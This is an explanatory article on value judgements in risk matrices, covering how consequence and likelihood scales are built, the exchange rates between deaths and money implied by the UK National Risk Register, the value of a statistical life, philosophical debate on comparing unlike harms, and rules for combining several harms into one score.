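# Value judgements in risk matrices: comparing different harms and weighing consequence against likelihood

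## What a risk matrix is and where value judgements enter it

A risk matrix is a grid that organisations use to rank risks. One axis shows how bad the consequences of a risk would be, and the other shows how likely they are. Each cell has a priority level, usually a colour or a word such as "high", which sets how urgently the organisation should treat risks in that cell. Other names for the grid are "heat map" and "consequence/likelihood matrix". A hospital can use a risk matrix to compare medication errors with power cuts, and a government can use one to compare floods with pandemics.

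Much of a finished matrix summarises evidence, but its designer also has to decide which harms of different kinds count as equally bad, and how much a worse consequence should count against a lower likelihood. People who agree on every fact about the risks may still disagree on both.

### Origin and use

The risk matrix developed partly in American military engineering. *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a set of slides by McAllister and Turner from the US Air Force and the arms maker Raytheon, traces this history through the editions of MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. The 1969 edition defined levels of hazard but had no matrix. The 1977 edition added levels of probability, described in words, and in 1984 MIL-STD-882B combined the two in a grid in its appendix. A version with numerical probabilities followed in 1993.

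Risk matrices then spread to many other fields. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists terrorism analysis, highway construction, office buildings and climate change among their applications, and attributes much of their spread to national and international standards. Cox adds that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. Elmontsri (2014), in *Review of the strengths and weaknesses of risk matrices*, describes the matrix that England's National Health Service uses and finds others in small firms, local government and professional institutions.

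Risk matrices are popular partly because a team can complete one in an afternoon, with little data, and use it to decide which risks deserve a proper study. Elmontsri suggests that the power of the image also appeals to agencies that want others to see them managing risk. It is less clear how much the image helps readers. In two online experiments with 2,699 people in all, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found that a matrix did not always work better than plain text. Matrices also appeal because they put unlike risks side by side, so a team can compare a fire, a fraud and a lawsuit when deciding how to spend one budget. Most of the value judgements enter through that comparison.

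### How to build one

The International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) risk assessment standard, IEC 31010:2019, is a leading reference. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reprints it unchanged, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) summarises its procedure for companies that develop advanced AI.

The designers begin with a consequence scale, an ordered set of levels of harm. It usually has three to five levels, from the smallest consequence of interest to the worst credible one. Designers can define the levels with amounts (numbers of deaths, sums of money) or words (minor, moderate, major, catastrophic). If the risks threaten different things, each kind of harm needs its own definitions. The top level of the IEC's sample scale covers the maximum credible financial loss, multiple fatalities, and irreversible environmental harm with community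 outrage. The bottom level covers the smallest loss of interest, an injury that needs only first aid, and minor temporary damage. The IEC deliberately left the levels between them blank so that every organisation would have to write its own scale.

Next comes a likelihood scale, which makes sense only over a stated period. In one of the IEC's examples, the chance that a supplier fails to deliver is 1 per cent over the next two months and 3 per cent over six. The population matters as much as the period. MIL-STD-882D, the 2000 edition of the American standard, has these probability levels:

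- frequent: more than 1 in 10
- probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10
- occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100
- remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000
- improbable: less than 1 in a million

McAllister and Turner note that these figures apply to a single item, not a fleet, which the previous edition left open. Suppose each aircraft of a type has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a certain failure. The failure is "remote" for one aircraft. In a fleet of 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5 per cent if the failures are independent, so the failure is "probable" for the fleet.

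The designers then cross the two scales and give each cell a priority level. A presentation in the archive of NDIA, an association of the US defence industry, has the grid from the later edition MIL-STD-882E:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
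| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Decision rules determine what the levels mean in practice. A rule may set how soon someone must act, or how senior a manager must be to accept the risk. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a rule that the organisation must always treat risks with both the highest consequence and the highest likelihood.

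Last, the users place each risk in the matrix by picking the consequence level that fits best and then estimating the likelihood of that consequence, which may be far lower than the likelihood of the event that causes it. For example, if a workshop has a 5 per cent chance of a fire and one fire in 500 kills somebody, the chance of a fatal fire is 1 in 10,000. If a death counts as catastrophic, the risk is remote and its priority in the grid above is "serious". A rater who used the 5 per cent chance of any fire would get "high". *Safety Risk Matrices*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page for defence projects, uses fire to illustrate another difficulty, which is that the rater has to choose one outcome to represent a range from no harm to many deaths.

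### Ordinal scales and expected loss

The levels on an axis normally form an ordinal scale, which only ranks them. Level 3 is worse than level 2, and level 2 is worse than level 1, but the two gaps need not be equal. This is easy to forget when the levels are numbered.

A workplace risk matrix from WSPS, a Canadian occupational safety organisation, rates consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. A consequence of 5 is a fatality or permanent disability, and 3 is an injury that leads to lost working time. A likelihood of 1 is a chance below 5 per cent in the next year, and 2 is 5 to 20 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of a lost-time injury therefore scores 3 × 2 = 6 and ranks above a 4 per cent chance of a death, which scores 5 × 1 = 5. If the top consequence level were numbered 10 instead of 5, the levels would stay in the same order, but the death would score 10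 and rank above the injury. This reversal would come only from the choice of numbers, since nothing known about either accident would have changed.

For this reason the IEC advises against arithmetic on ordinal scales in general. The same limit applies to priority levels. Koessler and Schuett point out that two risks at the lowest priority level do not necessarily add up to one risk at the level above. Arithmetic is safe when the numbers stand for something measurable. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a matrix from the International Maritime Organization in which users add a frequency index to a severity index. Both indices are logarithmic, so their sum gives the logarithm of the risk, which is frequency multiplied by severity.

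Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its amount, is the simplest measure built on real quantities. A 1 in 10 chance each year of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and so does a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 million. Many people would not want to treat the two alike, since a firm might survive a dozen of the smaller losses but go bankrupt after one of the larger. The IEC acknowledges that the product hides this difference and allows a weighting factor on consequence or likelihood to compensate, but cautions users to apply it carefully.

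*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ordinal scales with measured quantities and full probability distributions. That would fix the fault in the WSPS example, but it would not settle whether the $100 million loss should rank above the $1 million loss, because both figures are already exact.

### Which of the choices are value judgements

Koessler and Schuett write that the consequence scale sometimes involves normative judgement, meaning judgement about what matters or what people ought to do, and that the priority scale always does. They say there is "no single correct answer" about which harms are equally severe or how to weigh consequence against likelihood, and expect people to disagree about both.

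Whether a consequence scale requires a value judgement about how different harms compare depends on how many kinds of harm it covers. Suppose a railway's scale counts only deaths, with levels at one, ten and a hundred. Ten deaths are worse than one, so ranking the levels doesn't require weighing deaths against anything else. If the railway adds a column for money and puts $10 million on the same level as one death, the scale contains an implied exchange rate, an amount of one harm that it treats as equal to an amount of another. Accident statistics cannot show that this rate is right. A scale in a single unit avoids this comparison, but choosing which harms to count is still a value judgement. A railway that counts only deaths has decided that injuries and oil spills will not affect its ranking.

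Some cells in a risk matrix can be ranked without weighing consequence against likelihood. A catastrophic and frequent risk outranks a critical and remote one because it is worse on both axes. But any useful matrix also has to compare risks where one is more severe and the other more likely, and this requires a value judgement. The MIL-STD-882E matrix, for example, rates both a catastrophic but improbable accident and a negligible but frequent one as "medium". Estimating the probability of each accident, however carefully, doesn't settle whether they deserve equal attention. A matrix that treats the axes symmetrically takes a position on this, as does one that gives either axis extra weight.

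It can be hard to tell how a grid weights consequence against likelihood. The IEC says the example grid in its standard gives extra weight to consequences. Koessler and Schuett reproduce an asymmetric grid from the same standard and describe it as giving more weight to likelihood.

Ranking risks by expected loss still involves a value judgement, even when every harm is measured in one unit. Multiplying probability by harm is a factual calculation. The Ministry of Defence even allows a cell to hold an expected rate of harm, such as £45,000 a year, in place of a word like "high", and such a cell records only an estimate. But ranking the cells by those figures means setting a to exactly one in the rule p × c^a, where p is probability, c is harm and a is the weight given to consequence. Someone who wants to prevent the large disasters first will choose a higher a, without making any factual mistake.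 Somebody also has to decide how large an expected loss must be before treatment is compulsory. The IEC accepts this when it makes the decision rules depend on "the organization's attitude to risk".

### Fact, value and convention

Each choice in a risk matrix is a question of fact, value or convention. A question is one of fact if evidence could settle it, even if that evidence is missing. It is one of value if people who agreed on all the evidence could still have reason to answer it differently. It is one of convention if several answers would work about equally well and users mainly need to choose the same one.

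Facts and values are easy to confuse here because both call for judgement. One expert may guess that a dam has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing and another may guess 1 in 500, but they disagree about a fact, and one of them is closer to the truth. Interests can also distort such estimates. The Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the grid in advance may choose ratings that keep a risk below the level where managers start to look at it. Better evidence or an independent rater can correct this bias in a factual estimate, but neither helps resolve a disagreement about how bad a death is compared with a lost wetland.

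The probability bands of MIL-STD-882D are an example of a convention. McAllister and Turner say the numbers were "done by committee". The bands mostly step down by a factor of ten, then jump from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million because the committee did not have enough levels to continue in tens. It chose 1 in a million because the figure was familiar from munitions work and seemed unapproachable. Nobody's values required the upper limit of the "remote" band to be a thousand times its lower limit. Even so, two catastrophic risks whose probabilities differ almost a thousandfold can get the same priority, and conventions like this may change a ranking without anyone intending it.

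The table sorts the main design decisions. Some of them are mixed, and for those it names the kind that matters most.

| Design decision | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms to count | Value | A harm left out has no influence on the ranking |
| How many levels each axis has | Convention | Three to five is usual, and other numbers would work |
| Where the cut-offs fall for a single harm | Convention | Data limit the range, and designers pick round numbers within it |
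| Which amounts of different harms share a level | Value | The answer sets an implied exchange rate |
| The period and population for likelihood | Convention | Every risk has to use the same ones |
| Which outcome stands for a risk with several | Convention, partly value | Raters need one rule, but choosing the worst case is a cautious rule |
| How bad and how likely a given risk is | Fact | Evidence could settle it, however uncertain the estimate |
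| The priority level of each cell | Value | It weighs consequence against likelihood |
| What each priority level obliges people to do | Value | It sets how much risk the organisation will accept |
| Colours, labels and the direction of the axes | Convention | They affect how easily people read the grid |

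## Putting different kinds of harm on one consequence scale

When a consequence scale puts amounts of different harms at the same level, it implies an exchange rate between them. If 50 deaths and a loss of £200 million share a level, the rate is £4 million per death, even if the designers never discussed how much it is worth spending to prevent a death.

### Exchange rates in the UK National Risk Register

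The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment in which the UK government compares emergencies such as floods, pandemics and cyber-attacks. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared in July. Departments score each emergency from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions of impact (human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations), and the government merges these into one impact score. The previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), gives example amounts for three harms:

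| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Level 3 has the same meaning in the 2026 edition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a "moderate" risk in that edition means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions. The calculations below assume that the amounts for the other levels are also unchanged.

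Each level covers a wide range, so comparing harms within a level gives only a rough exchange rate. Level 3 includes both 41 deaths and a loss just under £1 billion, which implies about £24 million per death, but it also includes both 200 deaths and a loss of £100 million, which implies £500,000 per death. The boundaries between levels give a more precise rate. A risk moves from level 2 to level 3 when it would kill more than 40 people or cost at least £100 million, so at that point the scale treats 40 deaths as equal to £100 million.

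| Boundary between levels | Deaths | Economic cost | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | £10 million | £1.25 million |
| 2 and 3 | 40 | £100 million | £2.5 million |
| 3 and 4 | 200 | £1 billion | £5 million |
| 4 and 5 | 1,000 | £10 billion | £10 million |

The matching cost per death doubles at each boundary because the bands widen fivefold for deaths and tenfold for cost. In general, the cost that matches D deaths is proportional to D^1.43, where 1.43 is log 10 divided by log 5. One disaster with 1,000 deaths therefore matches a loss of £10 billion, but 25 disasters with 40 deaths each match only £2.5 billion in total.

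One argument for a rising rate is that a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand spread over many accidents. The government says only that non-linear scales let it show very large and very small impacts on the same chart. That explains why the bands widen, but not why the two columns widen at different speeds. The most likely reason is that powers of ten are convenient for money.

From level 2 upwards, the exchange rate between deaths and casualties does stay constant. Each casualty boundary is twice the boundary for deaths, so two casualties count as much as one death. The casualty column already combines injury, illness and effects on mental health, which many people would want to keep separate.

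### Comparison with the official value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life offers a check on these rates, because governments use it to decide how much to spend on safety. British officials call it the value of a prevented fatality. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, defines it as the value of a small change in the risk of death and stresses that it is not the value of a life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, so their value of a statistical life is £2 million.

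The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, or about £11 million at $1.30 to the pound, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. The British figure is far lower. It is published in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book*, a collection of values for appraising transport schemes. The London Economic put it at about £1.8 million in 2019, which would be roughly £2.3 million today, as prices have risen by about 30 per cent since then.

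The register's rate is therefore close to the British figure at the boundary between levels 2 and 3, and to the American figure at the boundary between levels 4 and 5. At the top boundary, even a casualty counts as £5 million, about twice what British departments would spend to prevent a death.

These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a chemical leak that would kill 300 people and a computer failure that would cost £3 billion each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in the next five years. Both are at level 4 in their own columns. At £2.3 million per death, the 300 deaths are equivalent to £690 million, so the computer failure is more than four times as bad. At £11 million per death, they are equivalent to £3.3 billion, so the leak is slightly worse. To apply the British figure consistently, the government would have to start level 5 at a loss of £2.3 billion instead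 of £10 billion, which would move the computer failure up to level 5.

### How governments estimate the value, and objections to it

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's behaviour or from surveys. American agencies rely mainly on behaviour, and the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) points to the jobs people take and the products they buy. Suppose that workers in one job face an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year and earn $1,420 a year more than workers in an otherwise similar job. Ten thousand of these workers would together receive $14.2 million in extra pay for one expected extra death, which implies a value of $14.2 million per statistical life. The department adopted its present method in 2013 and has since adjusted its estimate only for prices and real incomes, which raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 to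 $14.2 million for 2025.

The British figure is based on a survey of fewer than 200 people in the late 1990s. Researchers asked them how much they would pay to avoid an injury and what risk of death they would accept from a treatment that cured it, then combined the answers.

Both methods have weaknesses. Wages show how people value safety only if workers know the risks and could have taken another job. The Treasury warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and tells officials to use surveys only when they lack robust evidence from behaviour. An academic study reported by The London Economic in 2019 called the British measure invalid and proposed £8.59 million, nearly five times the figure then in use.

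Income also complicates these figures. People with more money will pay more to avoid the same risk, so a richer population produces a higher figure. This helps explain the gap between the British and American values, but the gap does not mean that an American death is five times as bad. Within each country, governments avoid the problem by using one average for everyone, which is itself a judgement in favour of treating people equally.

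Critics also object that the figure doesn't show who bears a risk or whether they agreed to it. A factory's neighbours may face a danger for which only the owners are paid. The Treasury replies that leaving deaths out of an appraisal would in effect give human safety no value. That is a good answer for an appraisal that adds up sums of money. A matrix can keep deaths in their own column, but as the register shows, it will still have an exchange rate, probably one that nobody has examined.

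The Treasury says that the value is not meant for emergencies or rescues, but it can still be used in a register of national disasters, because the register deals with disasters that have not yet happened. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people is, for each resident of the UK, an average risk of about 1 in 7 million, which is the kind of small risk the value is for. Once people are trapped under a collapsed building, the value is no longer a guide to how much to spend on reaching them.

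### Choices within a single unit

Counting only deaths still requires a value judgement about whether all deaths count the same. Suppose an explosion would kill 40 workers aged about 35, each with 45 years left to live, and a heatwave would kill 150 people aged about 85, each with six years left. The explosion is at level 2 in the register's column for deaths and the heatwave is at level 3. Measured by years of life lost, the explosion is worse, with 1,800 years against 900 for the heatwave.

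The UK government uses both approaches. It uses the value of a prevented fatality for road deaths, but Ricardo's *Damage cost update 2025* (2025), a study for the environment department, values the effects of air pollution in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with state of health. *The Green Book 2026* accepts both units and a third, the value of a life year. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes life expectancy as a common basis for all three, so that departments could keep their own methods and still reach consistent decisions. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't settle whether six years of life at 85 matter as much as six years at 35.

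In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to a single value for all ages, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* describes. The choice between these policies is a value judgement, which new facts about children's deaths could not have settled.

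Another choice is whether to treat workers and the public alike. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), sets the limit of tolerable risk at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. Workers have some say in the risk and receive wages for taking it. A consequence scale that only adds up deaths treats the two groups alike, which some designers will want because they consider a death equally bad whoever dies.

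The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that scores in the UK register mainly reflect impacts within the UK, even for events abroad. In the register's 2025 edition, a nuclear exchange that did not involve the UK or its allies is at level 4, one level below a pandemic, although it could kill far more than 1,000 people. This is defensible for a government planning its own emergency services, but a humanitarian charity that copied the scale would adopt a view about whose deaths count that it probably doesn't hold.

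How much a future death should count is also a value judgement. *The Green Book 2026* discounts most future costs and benefits at 3.5 per cent a year at first, but effects on life and health at only 1.5 per cent, on the grounds that extra money matters less to people as they become richer, while an extra year of life matters just as much. Even at 1.5 per cent, 100 deaths in 50 years' time count as 48 deaths now, and 100 deaths in a century count as 23. Anyone who thinks that a death is equally bad whenever it happens would use a rate of zero. The subject is contested enough that the Treasury commissioned an independent review, published with its response as the *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026).

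Most risk matrices avoid discounting by looking only a few years ahead. The UK register assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years and deliberate attacks over two. The government analyses slow-moving problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss separately, arguing that estimates of probability and impact work less well for them, so the matrix never ranks these problems against floods or terrorism.

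### Harms without a natural unit

As well as deaths and costs in pounds, the government's assessment includes harms that have no ready-made unit. To place these on a scale, somebody has to invent a measure or describe them in words.

Damage to ecosystems can be partly valued in money. The Treasury recommends valuing the services that nature provides, such as timber, recreation and protection from floods. Analysts can estimate some of these from the higher prices of houses near green space, or from what visitors spend on travelling to a park. These methods measure what people gain from nature, so they give almost no value to a beetle species that attracts no visitors. Someone who thinks extinction is bad in itself will want to give the species a higher value, which these methods can't estimate.

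A consequence scale that describes harms in words still implies an exchange rate between them, even if it doesn't give a number. The top level of the IEC's sample scale covers both multiple fatalities and irreversible environmental harm, so it treats them as equally severe. But poisoning a pond and poisoning a sea might both be irreversible. How many deaths the environmental harm is worth therefore depends on how each rater reads "irreversible", and two raters can use very different rates without noticing.

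Lost rights are even harder to place on the scale. A designer could count the people a government wrongly detains and start level 3 at 1,000 detentions or 40 deaths, which would treat 25 detentions as equal to one death. Many people would reject any such rate because they think a right limits what others may do to someone, however large the benefit elsewhere. A designer who agrees can leave rights off the scale and write a separate rule, for example that no plan may include detention without trial. The matrix will then rank only the plans that the rule permits.

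It is unclear whether public outrage and loss of public trust are harms or only reactions to harm. An older method paper for the UK's classified assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), includes both public perception and public outrage among its indicators. If outrage raises a risk's score, a danger that people already fear will rank above an equally deadly one that they ignore. Supporters of scoring outrage can argue that fear is a harm and that a government should respond to what citizens care about. Critics can answer that outrage mostly follows deaths, so scoring both counts the same deaths twice.

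The Treasury accepts that analysts often cannot put a meaningful figure on a contribution to national defence, so it generally compares the cost of different ways to reach a given goal instead. That works within defence, but it can't be used to compare a weaker border force with a flood. The National Risk Register has to make such comparisons, and they can change a risk's rating considerably. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that a failure of the water supply rose to level 5, the same level as disasters that would kill more than 1,000 people, after analysts found that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had expected.

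### Choosing which harms to count

In *Defining Risk* (1984), Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope argued that defining risk is "a political act", because the definition expresses the values of the people who choose it about how important different bad outcomes are for a particular decision. Their framework makes those choices explicit before any calculation. They applied it to six competing energy technologies and found that the ranking by risk depended on the definition. They also pointed out that the right definition can change with the decision maker, the technologies or the problem, which is a reason not to copy a consequence scale from another organisation.

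Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson showed in *Risk/Benefit Analysis* (1982) that American coal mines became much safer between 1950 and 1970 when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by accidental deaths per miner. Both calculations are correct. A government that wants to secure its coal supply with the fewest deaths has reason to use deaths per ton, while a miner deciding whether to stay in the job needs deaths per miner.

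Even naming the hazard involves a choice. In one report, the US National Research Council asks whether an assessment of pollutants should cover dioxins alone or all organochlorines, the class of thousands of compounds that includes them. The broad category suggests restricting chlorine itself, while the narrow one suggests controlling particular factories.

Counting only deaths is a value judgement too, though an expert might object that deaths are the real risk and everything else is politics. It leaves no room for people who, according to the National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, want to consider different kinds of injury or death separately because they think some victims deserve special protection. The conclusion from Fischhoff and colleagues is limited, however, because once a definition is chosen, there is a factual answer to which technology is riskier under it, and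 an analyst can get it wrong.

### Whether different harms can be compared at all

Some philosophers doubt that any exchange rate between such harms could be correct. The weaker claim is that the harms are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. The stronger claim is that they are also incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. The philosopher Ruth Chang separates the two ideas because people often compare things without a unit. For example, people can know that a massacre is worse than the loss of a fine old tree without setting a number of trees per death.

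Joseph Raz defends the stronger claim in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), though he uses the word "incommensurable". He argues that refusing to trade some goods for money is part of valuing them properly, so someone who would consider selling a friendship for the right price has not understood what friendship is. On this view, a community that won't put a price on a burial ground is not failing to work out its preferences.

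One argument for the claim is based on small changes to one of the harms. Suppose a safety board compares the loss of an ancient woodland with an accident that would injure 30 people, and cannot judge either to be worse. If the two were equally bad, one more injury would make the accident worse. Yet the board may find 31 injuries no easier to compare with the woodland than 30. In that case the harms were not equal, and Raz would conclude that they are incomparable.

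Chang accepts that the loss of the woodland and the accident are not equally bad, but denies that they are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Her main argument compares great artists in different fields, but it can also be applied to the woodland. Felling one ordinary tree is clearly less bad than injuring 30 people. The loss can then be increased one tree at a time until the whole woodland is gone. Chang holds that a small change of one kind cannot make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, the loss of the whole woodland is still comparable with the accident, and since neither is worse and they are not equal, they are on a par.

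The weak point is the step-by-step reasoning, which resembles the old puzzle that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. John Broome argues in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that "worse than" is vague in such cases, as "heap" is. Chang replies that people can settle a vague borderline case by an arbitrary ruling and lose nothing, whereas a coin toss between the woodland and the 30 people would leave something important unresolved. Chang's reply seems right about how such choices feel, but it may not prove that there is a fourth relation.

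If parity exists, a consequence scale cannot represent it. Suppose that 30 and 31 injuries are both on a par with losing the woodland, and that the boundary between two levels falls between 30 and 31. The designers have to put the loss of the woodland on one side of that boundary, so the matrix will rank it as either strictly better than 31 injuries or strictly worse than 30, although it is on a par with both. Wider levels make this happen less often but can't prevent it, because every scale has boundaries.

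The practical reply comes from multi-attribute utility theory, a method for choosing between options that differ in several respects. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's standard work on it, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), describes how an analyst can ask a decision maker how much of one harm they would accept to avoid a given amount of another, adjusting the amounts until they have no preference between the two. If the answers meet certain independence conditions, the total harm is a weighted sum, V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + …, where each x is an amount of one harm, v converts it to a common scale and w is its weight. Techniques such as swing weighting help people choose the weights.

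On this approach, anyone with a limited budget makes trade-offs, whether or not they write them down. If an agency spends £4 million on a road barrier that prevents one expected death, and rejects a £4 million scheme that would save 100 hectares of wetland, it has treated preventing one death as at least as important as saving the wetland. Stating such trade-offs is better because hidden ones are often inconsistent. An agency that prevents deaths for £20 million each in one programme and £1 million each in another could move £20 million from the first to the second and prevent 19 more deaths overall.

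That argument is strongest when the harm is the same on both sides, as with deaths in two programmes. A choice between a death and a wetland shows less. It gives only a limit on the rate, and an agency that considered the two on a par would still have had to pick one. Raz could add that picking the barrier doesn't show that the agency judged the wetland less important. Keeney and Raiffa's method also assumes that decision makers can always reach a point of indifference, which the philosophers dispute.

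The reply is enough for the designers of a risk matrix, though, because the matrix will rank the harms and so imply an exchange rate between them, even if no rate is correct. If the harms are incomparable, the designers have a reason to present their rate as a decision for which they are responsible, but they should still publish it.

### Levels as a guide to management attention

Practitioners can defend a shared scale more simply by saying that each consequence level groups harms that need the same management attention, whether or not they are equally bad. A flood that kills 250 people and a banking failure that costs £2 billion might both need ministers to meet within hours. A hospital can send a data breach and a patient's fall to the same committee without comparing how bad they are.

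The UK government has used its matrix partly in this way. According to the method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, officials used the colours of the matrix to judge whether a risk was likely to need its own plan or general planning for common consequences would be enough. If a level is used only for this, a poor exchange rate does limited damage, because the planner who opens the file sees the actual harm and can correct the level.

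Attention is also limited, however, and someone has to decide which risks to examine. One reason the same method paper gives for leaving a risk out of the assessment is that a more likely risk has a similar impact. Whether two impacts are similar depends on how the scale matches different harms. The 2026 guide goes further and presents the standard scales as a way for organisations to compare threats and prioritise their actions.

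The defence fails once an agency uses priority levels to divide a budget. Suppose an agency has £30 million left and two risks at the same priority level, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening. One would kill 300 people and the other would cost £1.5 billion, and both consequences are rated level 4. Spending the £30 million on either risk would halve its likelihood, preventing 15 expected deaths or an expected loss of £75 million. The matrix ranks the two risks equally, which is correct only if preventing a death is worth exactly £5 million. At the British value of a statistical life, preventing 15 deaths is worth about £35 million, so the agency should choose the costly risk. At the American value, it is worth about £165 million, so the agency should choose the deadly one.

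Splitting the funds equally wouldn't avoid the problem, since it would also treat the two risks as having the same claim on them. If the level alone determines who gets the funds, the exchange rate has the same effect as one chosen on purpose, even though the managers never meant to compare deaths with money.

The defence can still hold if the levels only select risks for closer study and a separate appraisal allocates the money. Similarly, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) says that the Treasury doesn't allocate funding simply by ranking projects with different objectives by their benefit-cost ratios. For harms without a price, *The Green Book 2026* suggests calculating a switching value, the value at which the decision would change. If a £12 million scheme would prevent £9 million of flood damage and also save a woodland, it breaks even when the woodland is worth £3 million.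 Officials and residents can then debate whether the woodland is worth that much.

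## Combining several harms into one consequence score

A flood can drown people, close hospitals, ruin shops and pollute a river. A consequence scale gives each of these harms its own score, but a risk matrix has only one consequence axis, so its designers need a rule for combining the scores into one. The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two risks, even when everyone agrees on the score for each harm.

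### Four rules and a worked example

Suppose a government scores risks from 0 to 5 on five dimensions of harm. Risk A scores 5 on one dimension and 0 on the other four. It might be a cyber-attack on banks that costs tens of billions of pounds and hurts nobody. Risk B scores 2 on all five. It might be a storm that kills a dozen people, injures several dozen, closes roads and schools, costs tens of millions and alarms the public.

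The simplest rule is to take the worst score, which gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 2. Taking the mean gives A 1 and B 2, which reverses their ranking.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights add up to 1, so equal weights give the mean. Risk B scores 2 on every dimension, so its total is 2 whatever the weights are. Risk A's total is 5 times the weight of the one dimension where it scores above 0, so A ranks first if that weight is above 0.4.

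The last rule converts the scores back to amounts of harm and adds them. If levels 1 to 5 stand for 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 units, A has 625 units and B has 5 × 5 = 25 units.

| Rule | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | 5 | 2 | A |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | B |
| Weighted sum, with half the weight on A's dimension | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| Sum of amounts | 625 | 25 | A |

### Concentrated and spread harm

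The worst-harm rule ignores every score below the highest. A risk that scores 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4 ties with risk A, although it is far worse, and a programme that removed all four lesser harms would leave its score unchanged. The rule works well for screening because it catches any risk that is extreme in one respect and needs no weights. It still needs an exchange rate between harms, because a 5 for deaths is worse than a 4 for money only if the designers have matched the two scales.

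The mean treats every step on the scale as equally important. Lowering one dimension from 5 to 4 exactly offsets raising another from 0 to 1, although with the amounts above the first change removes 500 units of harm and the second adds one. The scores from 1 to 5 are in effect logarithms of the amounts. If two risks score at least 1 on every dimension, ranking them by the mean is therefore the same as ranking them by the product of their amounts, and there is no obvious reason to multiply deaths by pounds.

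One reason to give spread harm extra weight is that when an emergency hits hospitals, power and transport at once, each service loses the help of the others. But the mean ranks 25 units of harm spread over five dimensions above 625 units in one, a very large advantage that its users may never have chosen.

A weighted sum has the same fault if it uses the raw scores, and its weights are easy to misread. Saying that deaths matter twice as much as money has no definite meaning without specifying how many deaths and how much money. If the designers redefine the top economic level as £100 billion instead of £10 billion, stretch the lower levels to match and keep the old weight, each pound lost counts for less.

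Adding amounts treats a unit of harm as equally bad wherever it falls. The ranking depends on how steeply the amounts rise from one level to the next. If each level stands for b times as much as the level below, A has b⁴ units and B has 5b, so A ranks first whenever b is above about 1.71, the cube root of 5. As b grows, the highest score dominates the total and the ranking approaches that of the worst-harm rule.

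The bands in the UK's National Risk Register widen faster for money than for deaths. A loss of £20 billion is 10,000 times a loss of £2 million, while the corresponding ratio for deaths is 625. Designers who use one table of amounts for both columns will therefore get at least one of them wrong.

### The rule in the UK register

The UK government's rule for combining harms used to be public. For its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), officials scored deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact from 0 to 5 and took the mean. A disaster confined to one dimension could therefore never score more than 1, whatever its size. Large disasters usually cause several harms, but equal weights still favoured those that hurt people directly, because three of the five dimensions concerned people's health or state of mind. An explosion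 with scores of 5 for deaths, 5 for injuries, 4 for psychological impact and 1 for each of the rest would get 3.2. A financial collapse with 5 for economic harm, 3 for psychological impact, 2 for disruption and 0 for deaths and injuries would get 2.

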